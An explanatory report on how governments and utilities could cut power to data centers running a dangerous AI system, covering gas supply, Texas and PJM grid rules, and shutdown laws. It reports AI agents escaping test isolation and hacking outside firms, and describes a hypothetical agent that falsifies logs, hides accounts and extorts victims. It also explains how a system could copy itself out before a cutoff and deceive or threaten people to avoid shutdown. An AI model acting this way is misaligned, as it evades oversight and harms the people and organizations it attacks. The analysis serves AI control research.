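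Storing this much gas is barely practical. Natural gas shrinks about 600-fold when chilled into a liquid, but a day's supply would still fill about 260 tanker trucks, or some 2.6 million gallons. The largest tanks that gas utilities keep for winter peaks hold around a billion cubic feet of gas, less than a five-day supply. Some suppliers truck in compressed gas while a site waits for its pipeline, but this suits a plant of tens of megawatts much better than a thousand-megawatt one.

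Closing a valve on the gas pipeline 30 miles away would stop a 1-gigawatt plant within about an hour. Thirty miles of 16-inch pipe at a typical pressure hold about 13 million cubic feet of gas, which is less than an hour and a half of supply, and the plant would stop before using all of it because the pressure drops as it draws the gas down. The site would then fall back on diesel, if it had any, and people would have to stop the fuel trucks as well. Some turbines can burn gas or oil, so a site with enough oil in its tanks could keep its main plant running too.

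Closing a data center's gas valve can affect fewer other people than opening the utility's breaker. A large data center often has a branch pipeline to itself, and closing that branch affects nobody else. If the site is off-grid, shutting it down does not disturb the public grid either. But if the site shares its pipeline with towns, closing the pipeline can also cut off homes. The gas utility's workers then have to visit each home before they can safely turn the gas back on, which can take days or weeks.

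Owners can make a gas cutoff less effective by drawing from two independent pipelines or storing some liquefied gas on site. Holbrook and colleagues describe both measures as ways to survive a pipeline failure, and both would help just as much in a deliberate cutoff.

### Who could close it

Pipeline companies open and close their main valves from control rooms, and workers can usually operate the valves by hand on site. The people who could cut off a data center's fuel are therefore easy to identify, but their right to do this to a paying customer is less clear. Under an interruptible contract, the company may cut deliveries when the pipeline is short of capacity. Under a firm contract, which a data center running around the clock would want, the company has promised a set quantity every day and could face a lawsuit for withholding it. The US pipeline safety agency can order a company to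 shut down a hazardous pipeline, but that power covers leaks and explosions, not dangers posed by a customer.

In Texas, developers increasingly build the last stretch of gas pipeline themselves, as Crusoe did in Abilene. The nearest valve may then belong to the developer, in which case officials trying to stop the data center would have to go upstream, to where the private line joins another company's system.

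Another group of companies could refuse to keep the power on. Many data center owners don't want to run a power station, so suppliers such as VoltaGrid own the generators and sell the electricity under long contracts. Bloom Energy, which makes most of the fuel cells, uses its own staff to maintain nearly all of its machines. Anyone who works for such a company at the site could shut the plant down without the data center's cooperation. But unlike public utilities, these suppliers have no regulator's emergency orders to follow. They have also guaranteed their customer a certain amount of running time and lose money when the power stops.

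Air permits give state governments some control over on-site power, mostly before the plant opens. They helped to delay Project Jupiter. Nebius, a cloud company, replaced the generators it had planned for a site in New Jersey with fuel cells, partly to make its permit easier to get. Permits have less force once the machines are running. When a resident complained about the fumes at Sterling, the director of Virginia's environmental agency replied that it had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" during an emergency. The agency may not have been eager to act anyway. *Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports on its part in the dispute over gas turbines.

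Developers can also pick their regulator. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year as temporary equipment without an air permit, then approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Texas issued a permit for a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks, for a $900 fee. Residents near a planned off-grid site in West Virginia told The Independent that the state had taken away local control altogether. However, the split at Colossus 2 means that either state could stop the site, Tennessee by acting on the computers and Mississippi by acting on the plant.

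Withholding maintenance would take much longer. Caterpillar, which makes many of the piston engines, puts the first big service at 20,000 running hours and a full overhaul at 80,000. At 8,000 hours a year, those come after two and a half and ten years. A campus with 500 engines would need about 200 of those first services every year, or four a week, so a boycott by mechanics would disable the engines gradually. A site with spare engines might not be affected for a year or more. Unplanned breakdowns would speed this up, particularly if the engines depend on parts from a single manufacturer.

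### Nuclear plants, solar panels and batteries

Most nuclear reactors run for 18 months to two years between refuelings, so withholding uranium would not stop one in an emergency. But operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown, and a plant that loses its outside power lines will usually shut down automatically. This probably makes it easier to cut power to a data center next to an existing nuclear station than to one that runs on piped gas. Small reactors built for off-grid sites could be harder to stop, since some designs would run for years without refueling or outside power, but Troutman Pepper Locke describes them as still being brought to market.

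Solar panels with batteries need no fuel supply and, in most cases, have no specialized regulator. Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric car batteries, with the grid as backup. According to Crusoe, it was available 99.2 percent of the time in its first seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime.

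Nobody has run a site the size of a large AI campus on solar panels and batteries. Solar panels need about 5,000 acres per gigawatt, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's report. They produce perhaps a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a steady gigawatt would take about 4 gigawatts of panels on 20,000 acres, or 31 square miles. The site would need 15,000 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 15-hour winter night, more than 200 times what Sparks has. It would also need another way to make breakers open during a short circuit. A spinning generator supplies a large surge of current that trips them, but batteries and solar panels supply a much smaller one that may not trip ordinary breakers.

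An owner who valued independence over output could keep a few megawatts of chips running on solar panels and batteries and shut down the rest. Outsiders couldn't stop such a site by closing a valve or blocking a road. Someone would have to go in and switch off the servers, or disconnect the panels and wait for the batteries to run down.

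## Who may disconnect a large computing load from the grid, and for what reasons?

Most large data centers still have a grid connection, and their utility can cut it. A US utility may disconnect any customer that stops paying, tampers with the meter or has dangerous wiring. A grid operator can also have customers cut off when electricity runs short, and lawmakers and regulators have recently been adapting this authority to data centers. All of these rules protect the grid or the utility, and none was written to stop an AI system.

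### How a grid operator cuts customers off

Grid operators keep reserves in case demand might exceed supply. These include power plants that can raise their output quickly and customers paid to cut their use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. It can call on customers with emergency contracts once its reserves fall below 3,000 megawatts, and they must respond within 10 or 30 minutes, according to the ERCOT slides in ESIG's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026).

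If reserves keep falling, ERCOT declares an energy emergency. Its last resort is firm load shed, which means cutting off customers who never agreed to an interruption. ERCOT's control room tells each utility how many megawatts to drop, and the utility's control room picks the lines and opens breakers at its substations by remote command. The utility tries to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and it usually rotates the outages, restoring one group of lines as it cuts another. Households seldom get a specific warning. If the grid's frequency falls too fast for anyone to give an order, relays in the substations cut off blocks of customers automatically.

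A large data center is easier to disconnect from the grid than a neighborhood. It often has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it with a command or two without cutting power to other customers.

Utilities have not always disconnected large loads in an emergency. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had to shed up to 20,000 megawatts. Millions of households lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running, as Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG recalled to Utility Dive. Utilities mostly rotate outages among distribution lines, which do not serve big plants connected directly to the transmission system. Texas legislators expected data centers to be the next customers spared this way.

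### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, gives ERCOT and the utilities several ways to take large customers off the grid.

| Provision | Which sites | When | Notice | What the site does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | New customers at transmission voltage, except critical industrial and gas facilities | Last resort | No minimum | Comes off the grid |
| Backup generation | Sites over 75 megawatts with backup for at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all its market reserves | "Reasonable notice" | Runs its generators or cuts its use |
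| Paid reduction | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | When ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours | Stays down until the emergency ends |
| Co-location | New large sites that share an existing power plant's connection | Under conditions that regulators set for each site | Set for each site | May have to cut its use |

The Texas Public Utility Commission can lower the 75-megawatt threshold but not raise it. News coverage usually applies that threshold to the mandatory cutoff as well, but the cutoff clause in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets no minimum size. The clause covers customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, so it does not apply to data centers that were already on the grid. It also does not apply to smaller sites on distribution lines, although a single megawatt is enough to run a copy of a large model.

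Before a new site can connect, the utility must have a procedure for disconnecting it and any equipment the procedure requires. Control room staff could later use the same procedure and equipment to disconnect the site for other reasons, such as an AI emergency, without having to work out a method during the emergency.

Under the backup provision, a site complies fully by starting its generators, and its computers keep running. But air pollution limits still apply, so a site whose permit restricts its generators might have to cut its electricity use instead. In the paid program, customers agree in advance to reduce their use and cannot also earn money from other reliability programs. Kavulla did not know how many would join. Some data center operators seemed willing and others resisted. He also thought the day's notice was essential, because the computing equipment is sensitive and worth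 billions of dollars.

ERCOT was still drafting the detailed procedures in the fall of 2026. The agenda for an October workshop, ERCOT's *SB6 Large Load Curtailment* (2026), covered how to group sites into blocks, the sequence for cutting them, and a software tool called the Large Load Curtailment Manager. Sites would also have to register. The tool would let a few people in one control room cut power to many data centers, but it would put another computer system between the order and the breaker.

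### The Crusoe and Goodnight Wind order

In July 2026, the Texas commission decided a case under the co-location rules. Goodnight Wind owns a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe was already planning a 265-megawatt data center behind the wind farm's grid connection, and it applied to add a second, 260-megawatt data center with Google as its partner. The data centers would use the wind farm's electricity directly and draw on the grid when the wind dropped.

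ERCOT recommended requiring the second data center, like the first, to shut off its entire grid supply in an emergency. The applicants objected that ERCOT was counting the same wind farm twice, since ERCOT could then cut 525.5 megawatts of demand to recover 265.5 megawatts of generation. They argued that the law let the state make up only for the generation that the arrangement took away from the grid.

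Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts when an emergency begins, and only the first data center shuts down. The second would take all 200 megawatts and draw another 60 from the grid. If both shut down, the grid would be 260 megawatts better off, because it would receive the wind farm's 200 megawatts and no longer have to supply the other 60. The commission used similar reasoning. ERCOT added that, if the applicants won, developers could pair a huge data center with a very small generator and keep most of the demand outside ERCOT's control.

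The final conditions, as set out in White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, are strict:

- the data center must disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction;
- ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' warning, but only "when practicable";
- the owner receives no payment and cannot join any paid program for cutting its use;
- the obligations pass to any future owner, and the commission will review them after three to five years.

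Construction Dive reports that the site must be able to disconnect by physically opening a breaker if necessary, and that the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. In a sudden emergency, the owner could have only half an hour's notice.

Crusoe argued that shutting down this quickly would cause hardware failures across its servers and might lose data. The commission replied that the owner had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. The decision is a useful precedent for how much inconvenience a regulator will impose on an AI company, although the company had agreed to the terms and the grid's needs were easy to demonstrate.

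The order requires the data center to leave the grid, but a site with enough power of its own could comply and keep its computers running. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Construction Dive, Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, wrote that this type of project now "essentially requires full backup capacity." He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run off-grid for a meaningful time, and he called this an untested assumption. Crusoe already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction at the wider site, though the application did not connect them to this data center.

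### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM, whose territory includes northern Virginia's data centers, tried to go further than Texas. In August 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power in the United States, to approve a new class of service for large customers. Two auctions in a row had failed to secure enough generating capacity for the region.

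PJM's plan covered new sites of 50 megawatts or more that had not brought their own generation or otherwise secured a supply by June 1, 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*, PJM would have cut power to these sites before it called on customers in its ordinary paid programs, and long before it cut households. The sites' owners would have received some compensation. PJM also proposed a registry of every site of that size, listing its location, its demand and whether it had its own supply. The registry would help anyone trying to find a particular AI system's hardware, although a site's power demand alone does not show what its computers are doing.

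FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted only two small parts, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

The jurisdictional problem arises because US law divides authority over the grid. FERC oversees wholesale sales and interstate transmission, while the states oversee retail sales to the customers who use the electricity. PJM is a regional body whose rules need FERC's approval, so it cannot easily decide which retail customers lose service first. Texas's grid has few links to the rest of the country and is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the state legislature could simply settle the question by law. Elsewhere, each state might have to adopt a similar rule separately.

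FERC does not object to interruptible service that customers choose. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* summarizes an earlier order on co-located sites in PJM's region, in which FERC told PJM to offer a service that works only when the lines have spare capacity and there is no emergency. Customers who choose this service must install an automatic protection scheme that limits how much power they can draw.

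PJM tried again on November 16, when it and other grid operators filed proposals in response to a FERC order to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. PJM mainly proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand and on rules for customers who bring their own capacity. Other parties have 30 days to comment, according to White & Case, so FERC is unlikely to rule before mid-December.

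### Requests to leave the grid and rules for staying on it

During the July 2026 heat wave, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Like PJM's warning to large customers in the same heat wave, the request was meant to relieve the grid, not to stop the computers.

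NERC, by contrast, wants to prevent thousands of megawatts of computing from leaving the grid without warning, as happened in Virginia in 2024 and 2026. In 2026 it issued an alert about computing loads and gave grid companies until August 3 to report back. Companies have to answer such an alert but do not have to follow its recommendations, so NERC also needs binding standards. Patel reported on December 2 that NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals on computing loads to FERC in November. Both proposals still need FERC's approval.

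In July 2026, staff at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, supported rules that would limit when a computing site may switch itself to backup power during a disturbance. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT had counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which computing loads of at least 100 megawatts dropped off the grid because of changes in voltage or frequency.

Data center owners will have to stay connected through a brief fault and disconnect when the grid operator tells them to. Equipment that can do both gives the operator better control over the connection, but no control over what happens inside the data center.

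### Ireland's approach

Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, so the Irish regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, had to deal with their demand earlier than most regulators. In 2021 it told the grid companies to consider whether a data center applying to connect could provide its own generation, and whether it could reduce its consumption on request when the system was short of power.

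In December 2025 the regulator made the first of these a requirement. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand they request, and that generation or storage must take part in the wholesale electricity market. A single national regulator made this decision, without the dispute over jurisdiction that stopped PJM.

The market requirement also keeps the plants in contact with the grid operator, while a Texas data center with a private power station can avoid that contact. But the Irish grid operator would use the contact to get more electricity from the plants, and it has no more reason than ERCOT to shut down a computer.

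### Using these powers against an AI system

The emergency provisions of Texas Senate Bill 6 all depend on a shortage of electricity. If ERCOT had plenty of power in reserve, they would not help it disconnect a site where an AI system had reportedly escaped its developers' control. If ERCOT ordered a disconnection anyway, the utility would have to decide whether to break its obligations to a paying customer because of a warning it could not check. It might well do so in an obvious crisis, but it would want an order from a government with wider powers.

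If the warning came during a real shortage, ERCOT could legally cut the site off, but it would have to let the site reconnect once the grid recovered. The owner could also run the generators in the meantime, which would serve ERCOT's purposes.

The notice periods are also a problem for containing an AI system. Thirty minutes is short notice for an industrial customer, but a 2-terabyte model takes only about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and large data centers have much faster links. An AI system that controlled its own files and had somewhere to send them could copy itself elsewhere before the breaker opened. Notice protects the owner's hardware and gives staff time to shut down in an orderly way, but someone trying to contain an AI system would do better to open the breaker without notice, preferably after cutting the network links.

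### Why cutting data centers first encourages private power

Any rule that requires data centers to be disconnected before other loads gives their operators a reason to have another source of power, though how strong that reason is depends on the rule.

The risk of an emergency cutoff alone probably does not justify building a power station. By the lower estimate of what AI computing earns, a gas plant costs about six months of a site's revenue, so it would have to prevent about six months of outages to cover its cost. ERCOT ordered rotating outages only four times between 1989 and 2025. Diesel generators and batteries are a much cheaper way to cover an interruption that might last a few hours, or a few days in a very bad winter. Years of waiting for a grid connection are a stronger reason to build a plant.

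PJM's plan would have created a bigger incentive, because owners who secured their own supply would have avoided the special cutoff entirely. But they could have done so without building anything on site. If a data center pays for a new power station 100 miles away and receives the electricity through the grid, the local utility can still disconnect it. A rule that rewarded only this kind of supply would relieve the shortage without making the breaker less effective.

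In Texas, by contrast, White & Case reports that a co-located site cannot count generators elsewhere as a substitute for cutting its own demand. This makes sense for the grid, since power from a distant plant might not reach the place that needs it. White & Case expects that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage long-duration storage and fully islanded microgrids, which are small private grids with no outside connection.

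Sites with no grid connection avoid most of these rules. They generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, ERCOT told Utility Dive, though they may still have to register with the state commission. Their owners would not have to install a remote breaker for ERCOT's use.

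## Could a government have a dangerous AI system's power cut in time?

In the United States, it is unclear who could order a utility to cut power to a dangerous AI system. According to Colgan and colleagues, if officials concluded tomorrow that a system had escaped its operator's control, neither the federal government nor a state could quickly and lawfully cut its power. They considered only American authorities and the sites where American companies' most advanced models run. An order to the company itself can work much faster, as one did in June 2026, but the company has to be willing and able to obey.

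### The steps before a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps and give a reason why each might fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Cut its network access and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
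| 3. Switch off the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the site | Data center operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of the site's systems |
| 5. Force others to cut its network links | Telecom companies, internet exchanges, the landlord | One missed route is enough to keep it connected, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
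| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first step, knowing that there is a reason to cut the power, has already failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents managed to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop*. During those four days, a government with full authority to cut OpenAI's power would not have known that it had a reason to. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three outside companies since April, according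 to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Companies have since built faster stops of their own. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described a new OpenAI rule: when an AI monitor flags an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

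A halt order still depends on someone noticing the problem. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

A power cut becomes relevant when the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why that might happen:

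- the developer does not want to act, for commercial or legal reasons;
- the developer cannot act, because the system is operating on its own;
- the system has turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it;
- people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

A capable system trying to keep running could cause any of these four events by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise shut it down. All four happening together could therefore be more likely than if they were independent accidents.

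### A scenario with a known location

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model from its developer, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it in someone else's data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of switching the system off.

Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It opens new accounts under the firm's verified billing arrangements, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than its victims can respond. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

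By the time anyone wants to act, the first three steps have failed, but people can identify the building that holds the hardware. An order to the data center's owner would achieve more than an order to the utility. The owner can cut the power to the agent's racks alone, while the utility can only disconnect the whole building, which would affect the other tenants and start the backup generators.

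If the owner refuses, officials would need a court order. Colgan and colleagues think this is the realistic way to force a shutdown, and they regard cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. Such orders helped Microsoft in 2010 and the US government in 2011 take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But *The Law of Stop* points out that a fast ruling does not shorten the time it takes to detect the threat, find the machines and prepare the application.

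Federal agents can also get a warrant to seize computers used in a crime. Getting one might be difficult here, because the main US hacking law punishes people who act intentionally, and the firm does not know what its agent is doing.

The scenario depends on the agent staying where it is. Colgan and colleagues exclude systems that can re-establish themselves elsewhere faster than people can detect them and issue an order, because cutting the power would probably not stop such systems. Staying in place is a strong assumption for an agent that has spent weeks inside hundreds of other organizations' computers. However, few hospitals or utilities own enough AI chips to run an advanced model, so the agent might have access to many computers and still have nowhere else to run.

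Officials may also have trouble finding the site. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could run in many more places than could have trained it, and most of those places are smaller and easier to overlook.

### Laws that let someone order a stop

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed 40 sets of rules on AI for *The Law of Stop* and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. That proportion is less striking given that 13 of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or company commitments. None of the 40 covers the hardware or the power supply.

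Only three of the seven, those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The other four work by suspending a service or withdrawing a license. The table shows the main existing powers and two American proposals.

| Law or bill | Status | Who could stop what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024; duties postponed to December 2027 or later | A person at the company using a high-risk system can stop it |
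| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Developers must respond to a serious incident, and authorities can order a suspension |
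| US AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a large developer to stop a model |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers and operators of computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down |

The European clause, the most often quoted, requires a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The developer must build this in. The company using the system must appoint someone to use it, and must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. No public authority can press the button. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for some systems and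 August 2, 2028 for others.

The European Commission has more power over general-purpose models. It can require a developer to withdraw one, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine may persuade a company to comply, but it does not shut down the model. The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines are also too long for an emergency. Developers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents with high-risk systems, and up to two days for the most urgent kinds.

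On paper, South Korea's law is better suited to an emergency. If people's lives are in imminent danger, any agency head can demand a shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in practice, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

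Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to developers above a certain level of computing power and revenue. If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a stop, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records. But DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would depend on the company to carry out the order. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

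Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. California's Senate Bill 1047 went further than most. It would have required operators of computing clusters, as well as developers, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In the invented case, that might have covered the data center's owner, the only party that could have stopped the agent. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez wants a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each point where people could halt it, and a public emergency power over the infrastructure the agent runs on.

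### What stopped AI systems in the past

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported cases. Perez used 80 incidents to develop a set of questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently answer them for the other 1,400. Perez resolved the models' disagreements with rules written beforehand, and decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm by hand. Excluding incidents in which AI played only a minor part left 1,213.

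In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 ended in various ways:

- companies stopped 76 of their own accord;
- regulators or governments stopped 58;
- courts stopped 41;
- platforms or cloud companies cut off 34;
- automatic cutoffs inside the systems stopped 32.

Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, Perez judged that in 340 someone had a means of stopping it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

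The result is very different for systems that act autonomously. Of the 35 such cases in which a stop was possible but missing, 30 lacked the technology and only five lacked the authority. So the finding that law is the main obstacle comes largely from deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, which nobody would try to stop by cutting a building's power. The 30 cases are also a poor guide to stopping a rogue agent in a data center, because 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

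The study has other limits. The database collects reports of harm, so it probably misses many cases in which someone switched a system off before it did harm. Perez did not count it as a stop when a company withdrew a product after the harm was over, which raises the share of incidents without a stop. The study's rules also classed deepfakes on online platforms as a legal gap, although reliable screening for them is also not technically feasible. The two models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in about 80 percent of cases, but their answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models' answers had matched and changed the answer in five.

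### The order that took two models offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Filters sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The company gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The department used export controls, which govern who may receive American technology. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

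A site with fuel for its generators can run for far longer than ninety minutes after losing grid power. The company did all the work through its own software, so officials did not have to find servers, deal with generators or disturb other electricity customers. As long as the developer controls the model and obeys, an order like this works much better than cutting power.

Anthropic obeyed the order although it disagreed. The government had pointed to a method of getting around the safeguards, but it did not publish the order or disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the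 method, then restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

The company lost its two best models for almost three weeks on disputed evidence, and officials had to stretch a trade law to do this. The order was meant for foreigners but also cut off every American user. Officials could do the same to another large developer. That same month, OpenAI delayed its next model at the government's request, although the company objected. But the order would have achieved nothing in the hypothetical case, where the developer had no control over the agent.

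### Would the law matter in a real emergency?

Colgan and colleagues argue that cutting power is most likely to help against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. The law would still matter in such a case, because the evidence would be disputed and the damage limited. The researchers accept that legal and organizational obstacles might quickly disappear in an emergency that threatened civilization.

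The answer is persuasive for the chosen case. It also means the law may hold people back early, when a shutdown is most likely to work, and allow one only once the danger is obvious and the system has had time to spread.

A different objection is that the government's existing legal power has been underestimated. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order almost any temporary change to the operation of the US electricity system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. Recent administrations have used it boldly. *The President and the Power Grid* recounts that in May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility to keep open a power plant it had planned to retire. A year later the Energy Secretary authorized PJM to direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort in a severe grid emergency, according to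 Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*.

The second order is more relevant because it applied to equipment on the customers' own property. But both orders were meant to keep generators running so that the grid had enough electricity. Using the same authority to cut power to a data center because of what its computers were doing would stretch it much further, and the owner would certainly sue. A determined Energy Secretary might still get a utility to cut the power the same day, since judges usually take longer than that to intervene.

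Someone would still have to turn off the backup power from inside the building, and it would be unclear in an emergency who should organize that. The June 2026 executive order on AI security assigns tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead, and none of the five was involved when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic a week later.

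## What can be cut when a system runs at many sites?

A power cut stops only the hardware that people have found, so a system that runs at many sites keeps going if they miss one. Large commercial models already run in several data centers at once, as Vox noted in an article about Vermeer's research. The developers know where their own sites are, but copies may also exist on hardware they do not control.

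### Training sites and serving sites

During training, chips process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, and they have to share these adjustments with one another. Developers therefore put tens of thousands of chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast links. After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the model, called inference, takes only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and compute the answers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

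The largest models with public weights take up about a terabyte. Recent AI chips have around 200 gigabytes of memory each, so one server with eight of them can hold such a model. The electricity needs are just as far apart:

- an eight-chip server draws about 15 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home;
- 100,000 of the same chips draw nearly 190 megawatts, before cooling.

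A training site of that size would be a large load under the Texas law, and its utility would have a procedure for disconnecting it. The single server needs no special grid connection, so no utility has a reason to know about it.

Commercial serving sites are often large too, because a company with millions of users runs thousands of copies of its model. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Shutting those down would remove most of the computing power available to any system. A system reduced to a few copies would get much less done. That might be enough to contain a moderately dangerous system, but officials could not say they had stopped it.

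Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of trying to contain them later, partly because nobody can prove that every copy of a trained model is gone.

Training may not stay confined to large sites either. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold every year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 400 chips in five years at the low estimate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high one. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large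 run together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centers.

### Finding the chips

Governments do not know where all the advanced chips are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. If each copy of a large model needs eight chips, that is enough to run about 56,000 copies.

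Authorities would probably do better to track chips than to search for secret data centers, since only a few factories make advanced chips. They could record each chip as it leaves the factory and send inspectors to count the ones already installed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that if a government gathers chips into one facility, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point.

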